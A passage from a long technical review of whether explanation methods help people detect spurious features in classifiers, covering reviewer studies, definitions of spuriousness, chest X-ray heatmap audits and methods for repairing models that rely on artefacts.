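This is evidence of over-reliance, or following a model's output when it is wrong. The clinicians over-relied on the model whether or not they saw heatmaps, so the heatmaps did not cause the problem, but they did not correct it either. Jabbour's explanation, quoted by the University of Michigan, is that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Someone who sees highlighted bones may not realise that the model is using age, or that the highlighting is a reason to ignore the prediction.

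The trial used an online survey. Clinicians might take more care with real patients, but they might also have less time to examine a heatmap.

### Why tests need wrong advice

Some studies test explanations only on correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but all the diagnostic advice in the study was correct, so a participant who accepted all of it would have had a perfect score.

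A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose a clinician has to give a yes-or-no diagnosis and accepts the model's advice with probability *a* when it is right and *b* when it is wrong. If the advice is right with probability *p*, the clinician's accuracy is

*p · a + (1 − p) · (1 − b)*

Suppose explanations make all advice more convincing, so that the chance of following correct advice (*a*) rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and the chance of following wrong advice (*b*) rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If the advice is always right, accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. If it is always wrong, accuracy falls from 50% to 40%. If it is right half the time, accuracy stays at 65%. An explanation exposes a fault only if it lowers *b*, which a study with only correct advice can't measure. Jabbour's trial tested *b* by including biased predictions.

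Even when explanations are meant to support an accurate model, they may help people little more than its predictions alone. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated eight studies (15.7% of those it assessed) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a model's predictions, and finally with SmoothGrad maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the maps, but the second increase was not significant. The maps always came last, so any benefit from practice would have made them look more helpful.

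### Reading a transparent model

A reviewer may miss a fault because the attribution is inaccurate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, avoided this problem by using linear models, whose weights show exactly how they reach a prediction. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

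Participants saw a model with either two inputs (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and were shown either the model's weights or only the prediction. Both models gave the same rounded prediction for every apartment in the experiment, so any difference in what participants did came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, each participant guessed what the model would predict for an apartment's price, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Ten of the apartments were ordinary. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high. The researchers measured how far participants' estimates were from these two predictions, because a larger difference meant a better correction.

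Participants who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions. But they did not follow those predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates. On the unusual apartments, participants who saw a model's weights corrected its mistakes less than those who did not. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, had similar results.

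The other two experiments suggest a reason. In the third, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights corrected mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants also saw a note saying that the apartment had an unusual layout, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the extra detail probably overloaded people, who then failed to notice the odd combination of rooms.

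This experiment studied mistakes on unusual cases rather than spurious inputs, and its participants saw weights instead of attribution maps. It still shows that a completely accurate explanation can make errors harder to catch. A map that highlights dozens of regions could have the same effect, but these experiments do not test that.

Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists use software for Shapley values and an additive model similar to the one Caruana's team used for pneumonia. They watched 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197. Jude (2020) summarizes the study in *Interpreting Interpretability* and reports that the data scientists tended to trust the tools too much. They relied too heavily on the explanation itself, rather than on a prediction as the clinicians did. A data scientist who makes this mistake might approve a faulty model because the tool's output looks reasonable,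 or because using the tool seems like a sufficient check.

### What the successful reviews had in common

The studies differ in who reviewed, what the researchers asked them to do and how easy the fault was to see.

| Study | Reviewers | Prompt | Fault | Judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues, newsgroups | Crowd workers | Choose the better classifier | Irrelevant words | Two models |
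| Ribeiro and colleagues, huskies | Machine-learning students | Say whether you trust it and how it works | Snow | One model |
| Colin and colleagues, huskies | Crowd workers | Predict its outputs | Background | How one model behaves |
| Adebayo and colleagues | Mixed experience | Recommend it or not, with a warning for some | Planted artefact | Single models |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Clinicians | Diagnose the patient | Age, shown by highlighted bones | Single patients |
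| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Crowd workers | Estimate the price | Too high a price for an unusual layout | Single apartments |

The clearest successes came when the fault was easy to see and the task directed people's attention to the model. A visible fault was not enough on its own in the study by Jabbour and colleagues, who had chosen heatmaps that they thought nobody could miss. Knowledge of the subject was not enough either. The clinicians knew that pneumonia affects the lungs and not the bones, and they knew more about it than the crowd workers knew about wolves.

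The difference between judging a model and judging a case may explain part of this. A clinician with one patient also has symptoms and test results to consider, and one odd heatmap could seem like a quirk of that X-ray. Someone reviewing the model could compare 20 of its heatmaps and see that they all highlighted bones. No study in the table gave the same people the same faulty model and varied only whether they judged the model or a case, so this explanation is untested.

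Comparisons within a single study are more reliable because fewer other things change. Adebayo and colleagues' general warning about spurious signals made little difference to how people rated the faulty model when they saw SmoothGrad or influence functions. The much more specific note in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' fourth experiment, which pointed out the unusual apartment, almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the weights. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but a specific prompt may help reviewers more than general advice to be careful. In a real review, someone would first have to know which oddity to point out.

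## Why a relevant-looking input can be unreliable and an odd one sound

A reviewer usually judges an attribution by whether the highlighted input makes sense as a reason for the decision. But how well the classifier works in use depends on whether that input keeps predicting the target. Both tests give the same result for "Posting". When the results differ, a reviewer can approve a faulty model or reject a sound one, even if the attribution is perfectly faithful.

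### Two definitions of "spurious"

On one definition, an input is spurious if it has no meaningful connection to the process that generates the target. Someone has to judge whether that connection exists. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, describes invariance tests, in which a tester changes a property of the input that "an analyst believes should be causally irrelevant" and checks whether the prediction stays the same. The test therefore depends on the analyst's belief being correct.

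On the other definition, an input is spurious if its relation to the target changes between settings. *Invariant Language Modeling* (2021) gives the principle behind it, which is that a model should learn only relationships that stay the same across environments. An environment is a body of data collected in a particular way, such as news articles or social media posts. For an input *X* and a target *Y*, the condition is

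*P(Y | X = x, E = a) = P(Y | X = x, E = b)*

for every value *x* and every pair of environments *a* and *b*. Checking it takes labelled data from each environment but no opinion about what is relevant.

Suppose a classifier looks for fluid in the lungs, and 200 X-rays at each of two hospitals show an enlarged heart. Hospital A treats advanced heart failure, and 140 of the 200 patients there have fluid, so the probability of fluid given an enlarged heart is 0.7. At Hospital B, most of these patients have their heart failure under control, and only 40 have fluid, so the probability is 0.2. Also suppose that a faint texture, which nobody can name, appears in 100 X-rays at each hospital. At both hospitals, 80 of those 100 patients have fluid, and the rates among patients without the texture are equal too. The texture is therefore a reliable input across the two hospitals and the enlarged heart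 is not, even though a cardiologist would accept the enlarged heart as a reason and question the texture.

The heart example has a real counterpart in models that write whole radiology reports. In *AI system curbs hallucinations in automated chest X-ray reports*, Page (2026) explains that an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs often appear together in heart failure, so a model may report fluid whenever the heart is enlarged, even if the X-ray shows none. A team at the University at Buffalo checks for such learned associations by hiding the relevant region of the image. If the model still predicts the finding, the prediction probably came from those associations rather than the image.

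A good sign of disease can fail the condition in the measurable definition. Suppose a sign appears in 90% of patients with a disease and 10% of those without it. If half of Hospital A's patients have the disease, 90% of the patients who show the sign are ill. If only a tenth of Hospital B's patients have it, the figure is 50%. The disease produces the sign equally often at both hospitals, so *P(X | Y)* is constant while *P(Y | X)* is not. A reviewer who compares hospitals therefore has to allow for how common the disease is before calling an input unstable. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) makes a related point about text. If the label causes the words, rather than the reverse, a reviewer should check how the words depend on the label.

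Eisenstein also offers a reason why the two definitions so often agree. A change of setting usually alters only a few parts of a causal system, and in language it is more likely to change how often things occur than what words mean. Relations without a causal basis are therefore more likely to break. On this argument, experts can reasonably use their sense of relevance to predict which relations will be stable, though they can be wrong.

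### One pattern, two targets

The table gives a documented case for each combination of relevance and stability.

| | Relation seems to hold elsewhere | Relation changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks relevant** | Tissue patterns used to predict microsatellite instability in bowel cancer | Signs of microsatellite instability used to predict a BRAF mutation |
| **Looks irrelevant** | Image patterns that people cannot see, tested on images of the same kind | The header word "Posting" |

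Microsatellite instability (MSI) is a build-up of errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA, and BRAF is a gene that is mutated in some cancers. Doctors normally use laboratory tests to detect MSI and BRAF mutations, but researchers have trained models to predict them from microscope images of the tumour. *Assessing genotype−phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning* (Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues) reports an AUROC of 0.93 for MSI on patients from outside the training data, and 0.78 for BRAF.

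Much of the BRAF score may come from MSI. BRAF mutations often accompany MSI, so a model can predict the mutation from the combination of cues without detecting any effect of the mutation itself, according to Technology Networks' *AI Cancer Tools Risk "Shortcut Learning"*. Dawood, Branson and colleagues analysed more than 8,000 patient samples of breast, bowel, lung and endometrial cancer in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (*Nature Biomedical Engineering*, 2026). When they tested models within subgroups, such as only MSI-positive tumours or only high-grade breast cancers, accuracy fell substantially.

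An invented example shows how a subgroup test exposes this. Suppose 150 of 1,000 bowel tumours have MSI, and 75 of those also have a BRAF mutation, compared with 50 of the other 850. A model that detects MSI perfectly but has learned nothing about BRAF would have an AUC of about 0.76 for BRAF across all the tumours, but only 0.5 within either group. At a second hospital, the tissue looks the same and the model still detects MSI perfectly, but only 15 of 150 MSI tumours have the mutation, so its overall AUC for BRAF would drop to about 0.54.

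A pathologist would probably not have spotted the problem from an attribution map, because a model that recognises MSI uses tumour tissue, where anyone would expect evidence of a mutation. Comparing the models with a simple baseline reveals more. On certain tasks, according to Technology Networks, the models scored just over 80%, while predictions from tumour grade alone, which pathologists already assess, scored about 75%.

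A drop in performance within subgroups does not always mean that the model used an illegitimate signal. The Pathologist's *Are AI models cheating in biomarker predictions* explains that the study contrasted confounded models with an ideal one, which would use only the biomarker's own effects on the tissue. But if a mutation makes a tumour more aggressive, a higher grade is one of those effects, and comparing only tumours of the same grade removes part of the genuine signal. A biologist has to decide whether grade is a confounder or a consequence, so the measurable definition still requires expert judgement.

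The MSI entry in the table is provisional for a similar reason. The Pathologist gives models that predict MSI as an example of the drop within subgroups. A good score at other hospitals shows that a relation also holds there, but whatever accompanies MSI in the training data may accompany it at those hospitals too.

The remaining cell on the right needs less discussion, since few reviewers would defend relying on a header word. Tissue images can contain similar inputs. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, reports that Bustos and colleagues identified two sources of bias, the research project a sample belonged to and the glass slide that held it, and trained their model not to use them.

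### Patterns that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly, often invisibly, so that a model misclassifies it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute such errors to non-robust features, which are patterns in the data that are highly predictive but brittle and that people cannot make sense of. On this account, the model is not malfunctioning, because the pattern it learned is real and the small change has altered that pattern.

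*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes evidence from networks trained on altered data. In one experiment, the researchers altered each image slightly so that a network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it as that class. A picture clearly showing a dog might be labelled "cat". Only the invisible patterns, not the visible content, now predicted the labels. A new network trained on these pictures still generalised to the original, unaltered data.

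A reviewer who insisted on sensible reasons would have rejected every pattern this network used. But as with any held-out test, the network's success on images from the original source shows only that the patterns hold for new images from that source. The experiment doesn't show that they would still work with a new camera or a different compression method, and they certainly fail against an adversary. This matters more for a filter for abusive images, which people want to fool, than for a model that sorts scans inside one laboratory, which rarely faces such people.

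Later work disagrees about what these patterns are, and the answer affects how stable one should expect them to be.

- *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. They would then be odd only in how little of the object they use, and should last about as long as dogs have noses.
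- *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) doubts that they are useful in any general sense. If they were as useful as ordinary image features, it reasons, a model should be able to learn good representations from them alone.
- *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some adversarial examples involve no feature of the data at all, and exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

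For this reason, the table lists the relation only as one that seems to hold. An attribution map cannot show whether it does, because scattered pixels may reflect a predictive pattern, a quirk of the network or noise in the method. Training a second network from scratch would help show whether the pixels reflect a quirk of the first, and new data from another source would help show whether the relation is stable.

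### Words that are necessary and still mislead

In language, the unreliable inputs are often words that are clearly relevant. Gardner and colleagues argued in 2021 that every simple correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, because context can always reverse a word's effect. Eisenstein replies with the sentence "the pizza was amazing". In reviews by people who like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with a positive label. Other reviewers might dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine any of them using "amazing" as a complaint. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

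His toy model makes the difference exact. Half of the reviews are about pizza and half about sushi, half are positive and half negative, and a number *α* between −1 and 1 sets how strongly pizza goes with praise:

*P(positive | pizza) = (1 + α) / 2*

With *α* = 0.6, 80% of pizza reviews are positive. On another website, *α* might be −0.6, and only 20% would be positive. The word "pizza" doesn't affect the sentiment on either website.

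Conversely, a word can determine a review's sentiment without correlating with it. Suppose "was delicious", "wasn't disappointing", "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious" are equally common. Then "wasn't" and "delicious" each occur in half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones. Neither word alone predicts the sentiment, yet changing either one reverses it. Eisenstein points out that such a perfect balance is very unlikely in real text. If positive and negative reviews are equally common, but "wasn't" occurs in 10% of the positive ones and 40% of the negative ones, then 80% of the reviews containing it are negative. A model could then learn to treat "wasn't" itself as a complaint and misread "wasn't disappointing".

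Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, supply two measures that separate these cases. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the label would change if someone replaced the word, among examples that have both the word and the label. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the word would produce the label, among examples that have neither:

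*PN = P( label changes when the word is replaced | word present, label y )*

*PS = P( label becomes y when the word is added | word absent, label not y )*

The probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) measure how a feature affects the correct label, not a model's prediction. In a film review, "Titanic" scores zero on both, because mentioning a famous film does not make a review positive. The word "not" can change the correct label when the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. If the first sentence says that a sum grows over time, "The differential will not grow" contradicts it only because of "not". If removing "not" changed the label of 90 out of 100 such contradictions, its PN would be 0.9. If adding "not" to 100 other pairs turned 40 of them into contradictions, its PS would be 0.4.

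Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a word as 1 − PS, which would be 0.6 here. They concede that this may be too strict, since context can modify almost any word. The definition is useful because it lets spurious words be divided by their PN. A model should ignore those with a low PN, which are irrelevant, but it has to use those with a high PN, which are necessary, together with their context.

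The correlation between "not" and contradiction comes partly from the word's meaning and partly from crowd workers' tendency to write contradictory examples by negating the first sentence. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* notes that the link is absent from text written under more natural conditions. The correlation is therefore unreliable, even though "not" is clearly relevant to the label.

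A high attribution score for "not" doesn't show whether a model is using the word properly, because a competent model should produce that score and so would one that relies too heavily on the word. Deleting the word doesn't separate them either, because the prediction ought to change. Joshi and colleagues say that a tester instead needs examples that share the suspect feature but have different labels. Their own comparison shows how hard it is to choose such examples. They tested for over-reliance on shared words, using pairs in which the second sentence repeats most or all of the first one's words but does not follow from it. The language model RoBERTa-large got 56.2% of these pairs right in HANS, a test set built for this purpose, and 93.6% in pairs picked from its ordinary benchmark. BERT-base, a smaller model, got 12.9% and 82.5%. Both models probably scored lower on HANS because it also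 tests constructions such as the passive, which are rare in the benchmark. A low HANS score can therefore reflect poor handling of grammar as well as reliance on shared words.

### Maps in the right place for the wrong reason

Radiologists can say where a disease is, so chest X-rays should be an easy case for judging relevance. The New Indian Express reports that researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, led by Parameswari Krishnamurthy, compared heatmaps from four vision-language models, which take both images and text, with regions that radiologists had marked. Their audit was accepted at the MICCAI 2026 conference on medical imaging.

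The maps from a model called MAIRA-2 overlapped most with those regions, followed by those from MedGemma and two versions of LLaVA. The researchers also compared the maps with simple templates that show where a finding lies on average. According to iXBT's *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), a Russian news article, the models' maps were no more accurate than the templates on typical cases. MAIRA-2 and MedGemma located the finding from the image itself only on atypical cases, where it differed clearly from the average picture.

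Suppose 85 of 100 collapsed lungs appear in the same part of the chest. A template that always highlights that part is right 85 times without using the image. A reviewer would find those 85 maps convincing, and only the other 15 could reveal whether the model had used the image. Overlap with an expert's marking therefore means little until reviewers subtract the template's score.

In a reader study of 124 cases, two radiologists rated MedGemma's maps above MAIRA-2's, the reverse of the ranking by overlap with marked regions. The researchers suggest that radiologists also want to see the area around an abnormality, to judge how far the disease extends, so a broader map can be more useful than a tight one. Two readers are too few to firmly establish this preference, but it is still a reason to distrust either ranking as a measure of what the models relied on. A map can be useful to a radiologist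 or match a marked region without showing what drove the model's answer. Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, told the newspaper that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. Removing the diagnostic information made the maps less accurate.

*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) found an even weaker link. On 637 X-rays, MedGemma placed 3.7% of its attention (weights that set how much each part of the image counts) inside the region a radiologist had marked. Boxes moved to the wrong place or drawn at random captured 4.2% to 5.2%. It is unclear why MedGemma did worse than random boxes here but could locate atypical findings in Hyderabad, though the two groups may have extracted their maps differently. Two classifiers trained specifically on chest X-rays did far better than a shuffled comparison on every measure, so the result does not apply to all models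 that read X-rays.

Some questions about chest X-rays can be answered without the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a text-only version of MedGemma answered 83.8% of 80 questions correctly, and a radiologist answered 81.3%. Always giving the majority answer would have scored about 76%. With so few questions, the difference between the model and the radiologist is not meaningful. A good score on such questions is poor evidence that a model used the image, and so is a sensible-looking attribution map shown with the answer.

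### What experts can foresee

Experts are still needed, because the measurable definition only covers environments for which data exist. The link between a chest drain and a collapsed lung, or between asthma and surviving pneumonia, would count as reliable under that definition at every hospital with the same treatment habits. A future change in those habits could break either link, and someone who knows how patients are treated can foresee it.

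Eisenstein goes further, arguing that no meaningful definition of spuriousness is possible without knowledge of the subject. Nearly every word correlates with the label, so a tester cannot tell from the correlations alone which ones to worry about. Nobody can write down a complete causal model of language, but people can state parts of one. For instance, the sentiment of a film review should not depend on which actors appear in the film, and a tester can swap the names to see whether the classifier's prediction changes. An engineer may also know that the hospital will replace its scanners next spring, which past X-rays cannot show.

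Outside knowledge can also expose a gap in the training data. *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning* describes a model that classified most image patches from mucinous tumours, an uncommon type, as negative for two hormone receptors. This looked wrong only because other studies had found these tumours to be mostly positive. The training set may have contained too few of them.

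The same paper warns that people tend to see and describe the features they already know. That bias would lead a pathologist to accept a familiar tissue pattern and doubt a new one, regardless of which is stable. Even obvious clues can fail, as when clinicians followed predictions based on highlighted bones.

Some of this may come from the question reviewers are asked. A cardiologist would say that an enlarged heart is relevant to fluid in the lungs. If asked at what kind of hospital an enlarged heart would stop predicting fluid, the same cardiologist could probably describe Hospital B. None of the reviewer studies asked the second question.

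## Repair experiments: does acting on a reviewer's finding help?

If a reviewer is right that an input is unreliable, a classifier that stops relying on it should do better on data where the input no longer tracks the answer. Researchers can test this by correcting the classifier and measuring its performance on such data. A failed correction is hard to interpret because the reviewer may have been wrong about the input, or the classifier may still rely on it. An improvement can also be hard to interpret, since most corrections involve further training or new information that could improve performance on their own.

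### Deleting words from the newsgroup classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers, who were not experts in machine learning, to repair the faulty newsgroup classifier. Each worker saw ten-word LIME explanations of ten posts and marked the words that the next classifier should not use. The researchers then retrained the classifier without those words and scored it on the web pages about religion, which the workers did not know existed.

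Ten workers produced ten classifiers in the first round. Five new workers reviewed each of these, producing 50 classifiers, and a third round produced 250. Each final classifier reflects successive deletions by three people. A round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so each final classifier took just under 11 minutes of human work.

The original classifier got 57.3% of the web pages right. Average accuracy rose over the rounds, and rose more with posts chosen by submodular pick than with posts chosen at random. Ribeiro and colleagues show the gains in a graph but don't give a final percentage.

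With submodular pick, the three workers deleted about 200 words between them, compared with 157 when the posts were chosen at random. They saw at most 300 different words, so they rejected at least two-thirds of the words the classifier appeared to rely on. They also tended to agree, with at least half of the workers choosing 174 of the 200 words and all of them choosing 68.

The workers never saw the web pages, so they can't have tuned their choices to the test. The result supports their diagnosis, but it doesn't show how much their judgement contributed. The experiment did not compare their choices with a rule that deleted every word in the explanations. Such a rule would have removed the same header words and names, along with some useful vocabulary. It might have done nearly as well, since the workers rejected most of the words anyway.

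### Three ways to correct a neural network

Deleting a word is simple because each word is a separate input. In an image, an artifact such as a plaster or a reflection may cover part of the lesion, and Pahde and colleagues warn that masking out the artifact can also remove medical information. Researchers have therefore developed corrections that change the network or add training images.

Right for the Right Reasons, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2017, penalises the network for responding to a region that a person has marked as irrelevant. In a simple form, training minimises

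*ordinary loss + λ Σ mᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)²*

where *mᵢ* is 1 for marked inputs and 0 for the rest, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-word classifier, the gradient for "Posting" is 3.0 when both words are present, so marking that word adds 9*λ* to the loss. Training can reduce the penalty by weakening the classifier's response to the word. But a saturated model would pay no penalty, however heavily it relied on the input. Someone also has to mark the region, which is impossible for a colour tint that covers the whole picture.

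Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) works on the network's internal state instead. It needs only a label for each image saying whether the artefact is present. From these labels it computes a concept activation vector *v*, the direction that represents the artefact. One version, P-ClArC, replaces every internal state *a* with

*a′ = a − v (v · (a − z))*

where *v* has length 1 and *z* is the average state of images without the artefact. All images then look the same to the later layers as far as the artefact is concerned.

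Suppose the state has two numbers, 2 for signs of disease and 5 for a plaster, and *z* is zero. If *v* is (0, 1), the corrected state is (2, 0), as intended. If *v* is wrongly estimated as (0.6, 0.8), the corrected state is (−1.12, 0.84), which reverses the evidence of disease and keeps some of the plaster signal. Pahde and colleagues call such harm to valid concepts "collateral damage". A later variant limits it by correcting only images that seem to contain the artefact.

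Another version, RR-ClArC, leaves the internal state alone and retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the direction:

*ordinary loss + λ (∇h(a) · v)²*

Here *h* is the class score. TCAV uses the bracketed term to test whether a concept matters, so this correction trains the network to make the concept irrelevant.

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) adds images to the training data. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) use an image generator to make a small, realistic edit that changes the classifier's prediction. A teacher, ideally a human expert, then judges whether the true class has changed as well. For example, if the classifier relies on a watermark to recognise smiling, the generator might darken the watermark on a picture of an unsmiling face until the classifier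 predicts "smiling". The teacher sees that the person still isn't smiling, so the edited picture is added to the training data with the label "not smiling". Retraining on many such pictures weakens the link between watermark and class. The teacher can label them without having noticed the watermark, because the task only requires recognising a smile.

### A comparison on nine datasets

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD and both versions of ClArC with two methods that use no explanations. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, on a small set in which every combination of class and spurious input is equally common. Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to whichever combination the network currently performs worst on.

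They used the squares, smiling, blond-hair and tissue images from their tests of SpRAy. Each set had a two-sided version, in which the spurious input matched the class in 98% of images, and a one-sided version, in which it was evenly split in one class and had the same value in 98% of the other. They also used 1,507 unaltered microscope images of ovarian follicles. The correct sign of growth is extra layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles also tend to be larger.

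The score is average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on a dataset's four groups, one for each combination of class and spurious input. The choice of score matters because the uncorrected network for the two-sided squares classified 97.5% of its validation images correctly but had an average group accuracy of 51.1% on the test images. The table gives test scores in per cent for corrections that were given the true group labels if they required them.

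| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two-sided | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, one-sided | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, two-sided | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, one-sided | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, two-sided | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
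| Blond, one-sided | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Tissue, two-sided | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Tissue, one-sided | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

Averaged over the nine rows, CFKD gained 19.4 points, RR-ClArC 14.3, P-ClArC 10.6, Group DRO 6.6 and DFR 4.2. Acting on a correct diagnosis therefore usually helped, and the explanation-based methods helped most.

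The comparison put DFR at a disadvantage. DFR works best with images not used in training, but Delzer and Bender took its balanced set from the training images so that every method had the same data. For most datasets this set had 32 images, which the network usually classified perfectly already, so DFR had almost no errors to learn from. The follicle set had 372 images, and the network still misclassified 18.4% of them. On that dataset DFR gained 10.2 points, more than either version of ClArC.

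CFKD had a different advantage, because its teacher was a second network trained on data without the spurious correlation, rather than a person. A developer with such data could train the classifier on it instead. Delzer and Bender assume that an expert could judge the edited images as well as this network did. But they generated four edits for each of about 1,000 images, and a person who spent five seconds on each edit would need more than five hours.

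Bender and colleagues tried a human teacher only on the squares, where anyone can see which part of the picture changed, and with a weaker correlation. The human's feedback improved the classifier, but less than the second network's did. When a teacher accepted or rejected edits at random, the classifier fell to the level of guessing. This shows that the extra images don't help on their own, so the gain must come from the teacher's knowledge.

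However, CFKD also improved classifiers trained on data where the chosen spurious input was uncorrelated with the class. Bender and colleagues infer that the teacher had passed on knowledge about other, unknown confounders. A gain from CFKD is therefore weaker evidence for a particular diagnosis than a gain from deleting one named input.

The quality of the edits also matters. With an older generator, the classifier corrected by CFKD scored 48.4% on the two-sided tissue images, below the uncorrected classifier's 55.3%. On the one-sided tissue images, even the best generator did not improve the score. Delzer and Bender could not find out why, because judging whether an edited tissue image is right takes a pathologist's expertise.

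The two papers are not independent. Delzer and Bender both worked on the 2025 paper, and the CFKD scores in five of the nine rows are identical to those published there. The baseline scores agree less well between the papers. On the two-sided tissue images, DFR raised the score from 55.3% to 71.9% in the 2025 paper but only to 63.2% in the later one. Small differences in the table are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

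### Group labels and the choice of settings

Every method in the comparison except CFKD needs labels showing which images contain the spurious input. Delzer and Bender also tried taking these labels from SpRAy, which had struggled to find rare groups. It produced no usable labels for four of the nine datasets, so these were left out. On the other five, P-ClArC still improved every classifier. RR-ClArC was less reliable. With SpRAy's labels instead of the true ones, its score fell from 68.7% to 57.0% on the two-sided smiling data and from 79.8% to 68.8% on the follicles, where the uncorrected network scored higher.

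Wrong labels don't fully explain the results. On the two-sided squares, SpRAy's labels were almost perfect, yet RR-ClArC scored 86.8% with them and 79.6% with the true ones. The difference probably comes from how the researchers chose RR-ClArC's settings, such as the layer to correct and the strength of the penalty. They tried many combinations and kept the one with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. Except in the follicle data, each rare group had only two validation images, so classifying one more of them correctly raises that group's accuracy by 50 points and the average by 12.5.

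With so few images, a bad setting can score best by chance. In a two-sided dataset, the two rare groups have four validation images in total. A network that only guessed on those groups would get all four right one time in 16, so a search over 100 such networks would find about six that looked fully repaired.

Even with more images, selection on the validation images missed good repairs that were available. For the follicles, P-ClArC's selected setting scored 76.6% on the test, but the same setting with a different way of calculating the artefact's direction would have scored 81.1%. On the two-sided smiling data with SpRAy's labels, one of RR-ClArC's 20 highest-ranked candidates would have done about as well as the best one found with true labels. Someone who saw only the selected network might have wrongly concluded that the watermark was not the problem.

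### Removing the artefact from the data

Correcting one network leaves the corpus as it was, so the next network trained on it can learn the same fault. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, instead remove the artefact from the training images. Their method, DictXAI, describes each image *x* as a sum of patterns *dⱼ* from a fixed dictionary, plus a remainder. It finds the amounts *αⱼ* by minimising

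*½ ‖x − Σ αⱼdⱼ‖² + λ Σ |αⱼ|*

The first term favors an accurate description, and the second favors a short one. DictXAI then attributes the classifier's decision to the patterns instead of the pixels. It removes a pattern by subtracting *αⱼdⱼ* from the image.

The researchers tested this on handwritten digits. They added a watermark to every training image of a 6. The watermark was a horizontal stripe, a dotted line whose position varied, or a small signature in the corner. They learned a dictionary of patterns from the marked images, removed the patterns most closely tied to the watermark, and retrained the classifier. In the test images, the watermark appeared equally often on all ten digits.

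DictXAI brought accuracy to within 0.7 points of a classifier trained on clean images for the stripe and 0.2 points for the signature, and matched it for the dotted line. It did best after removing 1.0% to 5.8% of the patterns. Layer-wise relevance propagation required removing a larger share of the pixels, 5.7% to 9.6%, which left sharp edges and grey areas in the images. Four other methods did not improve on the faulty classifier for the stripe or the dotted line.

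Schnake and colleagues used software in place of a human reviewer. To "emulate human oversight", they gave it a mask showing exactly where the watermark was, and it ranked the patterns by how much their attributions overlapped with the mask. The result shows that removal works when the diagnosis is perfect, but a human reviewer might overlook the dotted line or reject a pattern that belongs to the digit. The best number of patterns to remove was also visible only in the scores on the test images, so a developer without images in which the link was broken could not have found it that way.

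### When a repair lowers accuracy

Deleting a suppressor lowers accuracy, but removing a truly spurious input can also lower it, and more for some groups than others. In Delzer and Bender's comparison, Group DRO raised the average group accuracy on the two-sided smiling data from 51.3% to 56.3%, while the worst group's accuracy fell from 7.3% to 4.8%. On the one-sided tissue images, CFKD left the average at 75.4%, but the worst group's accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%, so accuracy must have risen in other groups. A developer who checked only the average would have missed both declines.

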